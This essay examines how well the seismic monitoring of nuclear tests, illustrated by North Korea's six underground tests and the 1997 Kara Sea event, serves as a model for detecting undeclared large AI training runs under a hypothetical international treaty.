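# Where the seismic-monitoring analogy fails for hidden AI training runs

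## The comparison and the terms it needs

Suppose one government promises not to set off nuclear explosions above a certain size, and another promises not to train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing. In arms control, checking whether a government keeps such a promise is called verification. Other states may have to do this from outside, since a government with something to hide will not let inspectors in. Much of the verification for nuclear explosions happens at a distance, because an underground test sends seismic waves through the Earth that instruments in other countries record. Some writers on AI agreements hope to monitor large training runs in a similar way. Whether they can depends on what a training run gives off that an outsider could detect, and on how reliably the outsider could recognise it.

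*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists four test-ban treaties. The first, in 1963, forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Two later treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union capped the energy of an explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid nuclear explosions of any size, but it has not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Its sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is nevertheless operating. IMS stations record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material.

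An agreement on AI training is still hypothetical. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree not to carry out any training run above a set amount of computing unless it is declared in advance and monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states would spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating the verification.

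### Training runs and their size

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that applies them to an input. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is that whole computation, from the start to the finished model. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a question.

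Developers do this work on specialised chips. They usually gather the chips in large data centres for efficiency, according to the *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. A cluster is a set of chips wired together so that they can share one job. The same cluster can do training one month and inference the next. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth (a faster exchange of data) than inference. That difference would help somebody with access to a cluster's network, but it does little for a monitor in another country.

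The usual measure of a training run is a count of arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, a single multiplication for example, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Four quantities determine it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak rate is the most FLOP per second it can perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another.

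The reference run, a worked example of the formula, is a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Hardware is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of AI hardware that computes as fast as one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. At 40% utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 7,900 chip-years. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

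The peak rate and the utilisation are both round assumptions. The peak rate is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the same chip runs about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Utilisation varies from run to run. At 30%, the reference run would take about 10,600 chip-years (39 days on the same cluster), and at 50% it would take about 6,300 (23 days). The example also assumes that every chip works throughout the run, and it leaves out trial runs, false starts and all later use of the model.

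A monitor can use the formula to calculate the most computation a site could have done. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example, can have performed no more than 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, which is the chips' peak rate multiplied by the time. But the site may have done no training at all, since the chips may have stood idle or spent the month on inference. A monitor who knows only the number of chips and the elapsed time can therefore rule out a large training run at a small site, but cannot show that one took place at a large site.

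The size of a nuclear explosion is also measured by a single number, the yield, which is the energy released in kilotons of TNT. But that energy is released in an instant, and a larger yield produces a larger seismic event, by a relation between yield and magnitude that seismologists can estimate. Total FLOP accumulates inside machines over weeks. The site's emissions at a given moment, such as heat, depend on how hard the chips are working then, so an observer can't use them to infer how much of the total has accumulated.

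### Detection and discrimination

A small example can introduce the terms used in monitoring. Suppose a village forbids lorries on its bridge but allows buses. A watcher who cannot see the bridge has buried a vibration sensor beside the road that gives one reading a minute. Wind and running water constantly shake the ground, so without traffic the readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. This background is the noise. Each crossing vehicle adds to one reading, and heavier vehicles add more. The amount added is the signal.

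The watcher sets a trigger at 16 and notes any reading above it. Noise alone passes the trigger about twice a day. A vehicle that adds 6 units brings the average reading to exactly 16, so the watcher registers it half the time, which is a detection probability of 50%. A vehicle that adds 8.6 units has a detection probability of 90%. The detection threshold is the smallest event that the system registers with a stated probability, so at 90% the threshold is 8.6 units. If the watcher lowers the trigger to 14, the threshold drops to 6.6 units, but noise then passes the trigger about 33 times a day. A quieter spot or a better sensor would lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

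A full bus may shake the ground as much as a lorry, in which case the watcher will almost certainly detect it but still not know which it was. Deciding what kind of source produced a detected signal is called discrimination, and it is a separate task from detection, with its own errors. One such error is a false alarm, in which a permitted or natural event is classed as a violation, as when the watcher reports a bus or a gust of wind as a lorry. More sensors may greatly improve detection while barely improving discrimination.

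The distinction had large consequences in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections would have settled doubtful cases but also given foreigners a chance to spy. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, which was not their only disagreement, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley observes that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from an instrument.

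Nuclear inspectors put numbers on such judgements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and Baker reports that it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. It defines the amount that matters (8 kg of plutonium, for example, though critics think this too generous) and inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. These figures come from inspected plants and don't apply to seismology, but they show that a complete standard specifies a size of violation, a probability of detecting it and a deadline for doing so.

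Proposals for AI usually begin with the first of the three. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give training runs above a certain FLOP threshold as an example of the violation to look for. A FLOP threshold in a treaty is a legal limit that negotiators can set wherever they like, whereas a detection threshold depends on the signal, the noise and the instruments. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP therefore does not imply that any system can detect a run of that size with 90% probability, or with any other given probability. Setting a compute limit leaves open the questions Daley rightly asks about it: how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon.

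Baker adds that verification can work in two steps. A cheap but error-prone method flags suspect places, then an expensive, reliable one examines the few it flagged. Doctors do much the same when they pool blood samples for a first test. The first method's errors are tolerable only if the monitor can carry out the second step, which in the nuclear case often means visiting the site.

### Remote and intrusive verification

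National technical means are a state's own remote methods of checking compliance, used without the other side's help. Satellites are the main example, along with radar for missile tests. The SALT I agreements of 1972, the first between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear arms, formally authorised only these methods, because the Soviets feared espionage and refused inspections. Baker also counts the IMS as national technical means, which stretches the term because an international organisation runs the network.

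Such methods work better when the watched state agrees not to obstruct them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should at least leave national technical means unobstructed, which would be new.

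For AI, Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" to cover any method that requires minimal or no access from the suspected state. A forum summary of their work, also titled *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, mentions remote sensing of data centres by their appearance and heat, monitoring of power consumption, and incentives for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is not really a technical method, and Baker lists human sources separately. Remote sensing and power monitoring measure the data centre as a whole, so identifying a particular training run takes further evidence.

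In their essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, find that people in AI tend to treat IAEA safeguards and arms control verification as interchangeable. Safeguards establish that a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, while arms control verification establishes that states are doing what they agreed with each other. Arms control verification can be extremely intrusive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, watched every truck that left the gate. It can also be entirely remote, and Panda and McKeon give the International Monitoring System (IMS) as an example.

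This division is the best tool for sorting the claims about AI, because most of the optimism concerns intrusive monitoring. Baker wrote the most detailed case for learning from nuclear verification, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. The strongest widely used system in each of three families of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure, and Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on very large AI training would resemble ones that states have already managed. That conclusion assumes a design in which chips carry built-in mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, inspectors check that the mechanisms are present and intact, and states keep verified accounts of where the chips are. This monitoring happens inside data centres, requires the host state's consent, and most closely resembles the IAEA's inspections. Baker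 does not claim that a sensor abroad could detect a training run. An appendix on the limits of the analogy suggests it could not, since uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up at some distance, and AI has no obvious counterpart.

Finding a hidden training run would be a problem similar to finding an undeclared nuclear facility, and the nuclear record on hidden activity is also less reassuring than the phrase "no known major failure" suggests. The IAEA's older agreements covered declared facilities, and Iraq came close to a weapon in the years before 1991 while inspectors visited neighboring buildings. Of the four states where the agency went on to investigate undeclared facilities, Baker finds that tips from intelligence services mainly or entirely prompted the investigation in three, and that the agency's own routine procedures prompted it in none.

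Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closer to the seismic model. They propose a "Global AI Monitoring Network" as the first layer of a future treaty's verification, drawing on the organisation that runs the IMS and its 337 facilities. The network would continuously collect power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and voluntary telemetry, and inspections would follow up anomalies. This resembles the IMS as an institution, but the data are mostly records that a company or a ministry keeps and hands over, whereas a seismic wave crosses borders without anyone's consent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves see a difficulty in interpreting the data, since a nerve agent like sarin has no civilian use while one cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons.

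Doubts about the whole comparison have grown along with its popularity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Shortly before his piece with McKeon, Panda himself published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the analogy's problems, written with the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche. The essay, as reprinted in Russian by Minval Politika, makes two arguments. The first is that the technologies differ. Nuclear material is far easier to track and count than AI components, states built and still control nuclear weapons while private companies build AI for commercial reasons, and AI is spreading into nearly every part of the economy. The second is that admirers of the nuclear order credit its institutions with restraint that often had other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes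 under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the expense, and determined states such as India, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway.

The historical half of this objection seriously weakens arguments from the track record. If states mostly complied for reasons of their own, a verification system that caught no large violations may have had few to catch, and Baker concedes this about the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The seismic comparison is less affected because it rests on physics, and an explosion shakes the ground whatever the state's motives. The technological half is the one that bears on training runs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a version of it, calling the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology.

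The analogy's defenders can reasonably reply that they value the experience gained from nuclear verification more than any close likeness between nuclear weapons and AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, choose nuclear precedents partly because these offer the fullest record of hostile superpowers building verification that both could trust. They admit that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements which experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A compute limit avoids part of this problem because FLOP can be counted. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" and thinks verifying training compute is defensible for the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and so leaves evidence before the model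 is finished. Panda and McKeon criticize the nuclear comparison but still count verification among the areas where it gives useful guidance, and they expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, put domestic AI governance ahead of international frameworks.

None of these defences shows that remote detection would work. They support joint technical study, careful definitions, chip accounts and inspections, and a reader could accept all of these and still think the IMS is a poor model for finding an undeclared training run. The IMS can detect a nuclear test without the host country's help because of six features of explosions and the Earth, which North Korea's underground tests show most clearly.

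## North Korea's underground tests, 2006-2017: what makes an explosion detectable from abroad

At 01:35 UTC on 9 October 2006, North Korea set off a nuclear device in a tunnel at Punggye-ri, a mountainous test site in the north-east. It was the first and smallest of six tests there, but seismic stations on other continents recorded it. Published estimates of its yield range from 0.5 to 2.0 kt (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, 2019), compared with about 15 kt for the Hiroshima bomb.

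### From the explosion to a magnitude

One kiloton is 4.2 × 10^12 joules. Voytan and colleagues infer from the shape of the mountain and the likely course of the tunnel that the 2006 device released its energy perhaps 430 to 500 metres underground. The sudden pressure of an underground explosion crushes the nearest rock and opens a cavity. Farther out, the rock springs back and carries the disturbance onward as a seismic wave. Only a tiny fraction of the energy becomes seismic waves. Seismologists call this transfer of energy "coupling", and an explosion is "fully coupled" when there is little or no space between the device and the surrounding rock.

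The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) distinguishes body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, from surface waves, which travel along the ground. The fastest body waves are P-waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves shear it sideways and move at about 60% of that speed. An explosion pushes outwards and so produces strong P-waves, whereas earthquakes produce S-waves and surface waves more efficiently, which helps analysts tell them apart.

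These deep-travelling waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from their source, so it is possible to monitor a large country from outside it. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September* shows recordings of all six tests from the Norwegian observatory's stations, about 7,360 km from Punggye-ri. The 2017 signal took 11 minutes to reach them.

Thousands of kilometres from a test, the ground barely moves. The high-frequency records of the 2006 test that Voytan and colleagues used all came from an array at Warramunga in Australia. In those records, the first swing of the ground averaged about 0.3 nanometres after adjustment to a standard distance of 5,500 km. An array is a group of sensors, typically 5 to 30 spread over several square kilometres, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test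 Ban Treaty* (2002). Unlike most noise, a wave from far away crosses the sensors in a regular sequence, so analysts can combine the records to detect weaker signals and estimate the direction they came from.

A good station may detect hundreds of signals a day, many from nearby sources. Software groups signals from different stations that could share a source, then searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin that best fit them. Finding a useful location typically takes at least three stations. The director of the IMS division said in a talk that the area of uncertainty shrank from 800 to about 100 square kilometres over North Korea's six tests (covered in the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*, 2025). Even the larger area is smaller than the 1,000 square kilometres that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows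 for an on-site inspection.

Analysts then measure the amplitude of the P-wave at each station, correct it for distance and depth, and average the results to obtain the body-wave magnitude, mb. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means ten times the ground motion. The 2006 test measured mb 4.1. North Korea announced its tests, but analysts didn't need its help for any of these steps.

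### The six tests and their estimated yields

Converting a measured magnitude into a yield requires further assumptions, chiefly about the rock and the depth. Voytan and colleagues compared the P-waves of the six tests with one another and with a model of how an explosion in granite behaves. *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment* (Pasyanos, 2021) instead starts from the seismic moment, a physical measure of a source's size that relies on slower waves. The table compares both sets of results with the range of estimates other researchers had published by 2019.

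| Date (UTC) | mb, IMS data | mb, US Geological Survey | Published range (kt) | Voytan and colleagues (kt) | Pasyanos (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.5–2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.0–10.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 7.5–32.5 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2–24.4 | 11.2 | 19.4 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3–115 | 18.8 | 23.1 |
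| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 30–300 | 250 | 367 |

The two sets of magnitudes differ by a constant 0.2, but the yield estimates vary much more. Pasyanos gives an uncertainty of a factor of two for every figure, and using a second set of seismic moments from other researchers raises his 2009 estimate from 6.1 to 13.8 kt.

Estimates of the 2017 test's yield have ranged from 120 to 367 kt. NORSAR first announced 120 kt, based on a magnitude of 5.8, then revised the magnitude to 6.1 and the yield to 250 kt. *Yield estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy model* (Chaves, Lay and Voytan, 2018) gives 230 ± 50 kt. Pasyanos's estimate of 367 kt falls to 303 kt with the second set of moments. An American Geophysical Union press release, *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), cites a reported US intelligence estimate of 140 kt. The intelligence agencies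 usually allow a factor of two either way.

Seismologists know the relative sizes of the tests much better than the absolute sizes. Waves from neighbouring explosions follow nearly the same path to a given station, so the path's effects largely cancel out when the tests are compared. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist at NORSAR, says in the AGU release that if North Korea disclosed the exact yield of one test, his colleagues could calculate the others accurately.

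### Converting magnitude into yield

For fully coupled explosions in hard rock, a standard relation is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences takes it from studies of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, and cites a 1992 paper by Ringdal and colleagues. At 1 kt the logarithm is zero, so mb is 4.45. At 10 kt it is 5.20 and at 0.1 kt it is 3.70. A tenfold increase in yield therefore adds 0.75 to the magnitude, which means 5.6 times the ground motion. The increase is less than tenfold because testers usually bury larger devices deeper, where they couple less efficiently.

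That explanation does not fit very small tests, because a tester is unlikely to bury them as shallowly as the relation implies. Below mb 4, the National Research Council therefore uses 1.0 instead of 0.75, which gives mb 3.45 for 0.1 kt. This is the cautious choice for a monitor, because a given small magnitude then corresponds to a larger yield.

The constant 4.45 applies where P-waves travel efficiently, as they do from eastern Kazakhstan. For the American test site in Nevada the constant is 4.05, because the hot mantle below the site absorbs more of the signal. NORSAR had no reliable yields from North Korea, so it used a constant of 4.3 from Novaya Zemlya, a Russian Arctic test site. A magnitude of 6.1 gives a yield of 158 kt with the Kazakh constant, 251 kt with NORSAR's and 541 kt with Nevada's.

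The National Research Council considered the Kazakh relation valid for North Korea. For the 2006 test, however, it gives 0.34 kt from the IMS magnitude or 0.63 kt from the American one, well below the 1.4 and 1.7 kt in the table. Voytan and colleagues reject using it for North Korea and fit their own relation to the six tests, mb = 4.13 + 0.9 log10(Y), using the American magnitudes. They suggest that one reason for the difference is that North Korea buried its smaller tests much deeper than containment required, which reduced the signal per kiloton. This is plausible, but their relation depends on their own yield estimates, and nobody outside North Korea has a directly measured yield to check those against.

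### How small an explosion the IMS can detect

The National Research Council states its thresholds for a 90% chance of detection at three or more stations, which is enough to locate the event. Its table gives thresholds for the main seismic stations and converts them to yields for fully coupled explosions in hard rock:

| Area | Threshold (mb) | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where waves travel poorly |
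|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 0.22 kt | 0.56 kt |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 0.09 kt | 0.22 kt |

All of North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China have old rock that carries seismic waves well, while Iran and much of Turkey do not. The 2006 test had a magnitude of mb 4.1, which was 0.7 above the threshold for a 90% chance of detection in Asia, so its signal was about five times as strong as that threshold required.

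These figures are for 38 stations in late 2007. The Council expected the full network of 50 to lower the threshold by another 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean. Seismic coverage was weakest in the southern oceans, where underwater sound sensors make up for much of the gap. For places that especially concern the United States, the Council puts the threshold for stations within 1,600 km of the source at mb 2.8, or about 20 tonnes.

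A newer official figure is less ambitious. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, which runs the IMS, says the system can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes and above (CTBTO, 2026). He doesn't give a probability or a region. His figure is close to the Council's 0.56 kt for rock that transmits seismic waves poorly, anywhere in the world, and is probably best read as a capability that holds everywhere, with better performance across most of Asia and Europe.

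He was responding to questions about an American allegation that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denies the allegation, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) places both far below 500 tonnes and says that this data alone cannot establish their cause with confidence. The IMS thus detected events well below its stated capability, but the signals were too weak to tell whether they came from explosions. The treaty provides other ways to settle such a dispute, including on-site inspection, but they become available only if it enters into force.

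Even smaller explosions may leave no seismic record. India announced two sub-kiloton tests on 13 May 1998, but the stations that had clearly recorded its larger test two days earlier detected nothing. The National Academy of Sciences concludes that any signal must have been at least 500 times smaller than the one on 11 May. It leaves open whether the tests took place.

### Ten small explosions in place of a large one

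A state that wanted to test a 10 kt device might try to attract less attention by setting off ten 1 kt explosions on different days. In hard rock, the single 10 kt explosion would register mb 5.20. Each 1 kt explosion would register mb 4.45, which is 1.05 above the detection threshold for Asia, or about 11 times the ground motion at that threshold. The monitor would very probably detect all ten, and each would violate a ban on all nuclear explosions.

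Repeated testing gives the monitor more chances to detect an explosion. Even if each of ten explosions had only a 50% chance of detection, the probability of missing all ten would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, if the chances were independent. The real probability would be higher because explosions at one site share the same rock and much the same monitoring stations, but the state would still risk detection with each test.

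A country that split a 10 kt test into ten 1 kt explosions would not get the data it wanted. A 10 kt test is meant to show whether a particular device releases 10 kt, which depends on a nuclear reaction running its course inside that device in an instant. Weapon designers might learn something useful from the smaller explosions about how 1 kt devices behave, but they could not add the results together to find out whether the 10 kt device works. The size of a training run, by contrast, is the total number of operations it performs.

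### Six features behind the threshold

A figure such as 0.09 kt at 90% probability helps a treaty only because it connects a signal at a distant station to the act that the parties have banned. With underground explosions, that connection depends on six features:

1. The act happens at one instant in one place and cannot be divided.
2. Its signal crosses borders unasked.
3. The signal grows with the regulated quantity by a measured law.
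4. Look-alikes differ physically from the act and occur at a steady rate.
5. The regulated quantity tracks what the parties to the treaty care about.
6. The act leaves a specific trace.

An explosion happens at a single time and place, so analysts can combine records from Norway, Australia and elsewhere into one event. This approach has few weaknesses for nuclear tests. Even if a state spreads its testing programme over years, as North Korea did, monitors can count each test as a separate and complete event.

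Smaller explosions are also harder to monitor from abroad. Below 1 kt, distant stations may detect the signal, but it is often too weak to identify as an explosion. The monitor then needs stations within about 1,600 km, which other governments have to host. Western seismologists had documented from afar most of the 340 underground nuclear explosions at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers gained access to archives of recordings from Central Asia and found 26 more, most of them below 1 kt.

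Geology is the main complication in estimating yield from a seismic signal, and it once caused a serious diplomatic dispute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kt. The Reagan administration suspected violations because Soviet tests produced larger signals than American tests of known size in Nevada. Under the relation for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a test exactly at the limit registers mb 6.08. Using the Nevada constant, the same magnitude gives a yield of about 510 kt, which would appear to be more than three times the limit. Seismologists argued that the rock explained the difference, and later measurements at both test sites supported them.

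The strength of the signal also depends on the material around the device. The National Academy of Sciences estimates that an explosion in soft rock may need ten or more times the yield to produce the same magnitude as one in hard rock, while one in clay or water may need a tenth or less. Pasyanos finds that gas-filled pores in the rock have an even larger effect than the type of rock. The thresholds in the table do not cover explosions in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal. The 2002 review judged this method difficult to carry out, and found that the IMS would have a significant chance of detecting all but very low yields. Because the relation between signal and yield varies with the setting, a monitor who is unsure of the setting may misjudge the yield severalfold.

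Earthquakes are the most common events that can resemble a nuclear test. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4.0 worldwide, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit below that, which implies about 84 a day above the Asian threshold of 3.4. Because the rate is steady, a monitoring organisation can plan how many events its analysts must examine and how many false alarms to expect. Large chemical explosions are much rarer, with at most a few a year at magnitude 4 or above, but they can be harder to classify. A single chemical charge fired deep underground produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear test. Mining companies almost always fire many small charges in sequence, which spreads out the signal and lets analysts distinguish it from that of a nuclear test.

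Yield is a reasonable guide to what worries other governments, since it measures a weapon's destructive power. Outsiders could tell that North Korea's weapons programme was making progress from the rise in yield from around 1 kt in 2006 to perhaps 250 kt in 2017. But they could not determine a weapon's design from its yield. NORSAR could not tell from seismic data alone whether the 2017 device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed. Thorne Lay, one of the seismologists who estimated its yield, says in the AGU release that a fission bomb boosted by some fusion could also have produced 250 kt. A small yield can also mislead people. Gibbons recalls that many dismissed the 2006 test as a sign that North Korea lacked the technology.

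The last feature lets the monitor confirm what the seismic record suggests. Commercial satellite images showed landslides on the mountain after the 2017 test, and an underground nuclear explosion can leak radioactive gases, such as radioactive xenon, that chemical explosions don't produce. But these gases may never reach a sensor. When NORSAR wrote its summary, no station in the international network had recorded radioactivity that could be linked to the 2017 test. Much of the radioactive material stays underground near the cavity, and inspectors would need access to the site to look for it.

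## The Kara Sea event of 1997: telling an explosion from an earthquake

At 02:11 UTC on 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a disturbance of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. The constant for that region gives a yield of about 0.16 kt for a fully coupled explosion of this magnitude. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty less than a year earlier, so even an explosion that small would have broken its commitment.

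CIA analysts initially told senior officials that the Kara Sea event was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the accusation appeared in the *Washington Times* twelve days after the event. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government publicly described a seismic event "with explosive characteristics", and Russia's atomic energy minister replied that it was "an ordinary earthquake".

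The suspicion had some basis. A panel convened by the CIA later concluded that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal and colleagues, 1997) reports that the first analysis by the prototype of the treaty's data centre, then in Virginia, allowed for a source on land and found explosion-like signals. The best-placed array, in northern Norway, was also out of service for repairs.

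### Where the event happened

The data centre's software had located the event within about an hour. Ringdal's group at NORSAR, working with Russian colleagues on the Kola Peninsula, then collected records from stations outside the international network. They soon placed the event under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. Their best estimate of its location is about 130 km south-east of the Soviet test of 24 October 1990.

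Recordings from a single station were enough to rule out the test site as the source. The gap between the arrivals of the P-waves and the slower S-waves grows with distance from the source. In *Nature*, the Columbia University seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) compared recordings of the August event and the 1990 test made at Kevo, a station in northern Finland. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the August event, which fits a source some 80 km farther from the station.

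The sea there is around 400 metres deep. A tester would have had to drill into the seabed from a large, conspicuous rig or fire the device in the water, which would have made very loud underwater sound. Richards and Kim therefore considered the location enough to conclude that the event was an earthquake.

The American government took until 4 November to rule out a nuclear test. Even then, the CIA's panel said experts could not be certain whether the event was an earthquake or some other explosion. Richards and Kim thought the event showed that seismologists could monitor the Russian test site down to magnitude 3, while the panel thought it showed how hard it is to identify very small tests. Both readings are defensible, because seismologists located the source easily but had difficulty classifying it from the waves alone.

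### Two kinds of source

An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement to reach any station is a push away from the source. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock would make P-waves but no S-waves.

In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. Each block squeezes the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it, so some stations record a first push and others a first pull. The sliding also shears the rock, which makes strong S-waves.

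Real explosions do make some S-waves. For example, cracks opening around the cavity produce them, and part of the P-wave turns into S-waves when it reflects off the ground surface. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009), a review of the field, says that the physical cause of these waves remains poorly understood. Seismologists therefore rely heavily on records of known explosions and earthquakes, and look for measurements, called discriminants, that differ between the two groups.

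The international data centre uses discriminants to screen out events that look natural. It does not declare the rest to be explosions, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* (Richards, 2000) reports that the prototype centre's bulletin listed about 50 events a day, or some 100,000 in its first five years.

### Location and depth

About 70% of earthquakes happen under the ocean. If analysts are confident that an event was at sea and underwater microphones recorded no explosion, they can screen it out, whatever its magnitude.

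Depth is equally decisive when analysts can measure it. Nobody can put a nuclear device 10 km underground, so a source deeper than that is almost certainly natural. But depth is hard to measure because, at distant stations, signals from a deep source look much like those from a shallower one that began slightly earlier. The data centre's experimental test requires 97.5% confidence that the source was below 10 km, with an extra allowance for errors in its model of the Earth. Bowers and Selby report that only about 15% of the events in the bulletin pass.

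In 1997 Ringdal and colleagues could not determine how deep the Kara Sea event was. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, tried again with arrival times from 23 stations, including the nearest one, Amderma, on the Russian mainland. They concluded that the source could not have been shallower than 10 km and was most likely about 20 km down. They also noted that the records lacked the repeated pulses produced by the gas bubble of an underwater explosion.

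This is the strongest evidence for an earthquake, though it came more than four years after the event. It also depends on good data and a good regional model. The calculation could not determine the depth without both the P-wave and S-wave times from Amderma.

### P-waves against S-waves

When a small event occurs on land near a test site, its location may not show whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, and its depth may be unmeasurable. Analysts then compare the strength of the P-waves with that of the S-waves. This P/S ratio is usually higher for explosions. The difference is clearest at high frequencies, above roughly 2 to 4 cycles per second (Hz), but those vibrations fade over long distances, so the method needs a station within about 1,600 km.

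The Kara Sea event had a much lower P/S ratio at Kevo than past nuclear tests. Hartse's *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that above 4 Hz the ratio was in line with those of the region's earthquakes and clearly separate from those of nuclear explosions. Richards reports that the method works down to magnitude 3 and possibly lower. In a preliminary trial on the data centre's records, it screened out more than 60% of events of magnitude 3.5 or above.

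NORSAR's scientists were not convinced. In *P/S ratios for seismic events near Novaya Zemlya*, Ringdal (1997) examined nuclear tests there with magnitudes from 3.8 to 6.0 and found that the P/S ratio rose with the size of the explosion. Seismologists using records from Kevo had compared a magnitude 3.5 event with explosions about two magnitude units larger, so size might explain part of the difference. Ringdal conceded that his records covered 1 to 3 Hz, below the range in which the method works best. A later theory that Bowers and Selby discuss gives his warning some support, because it implies that the frequency at which the ratio becomes reliable depends on the explosion's size and depth.

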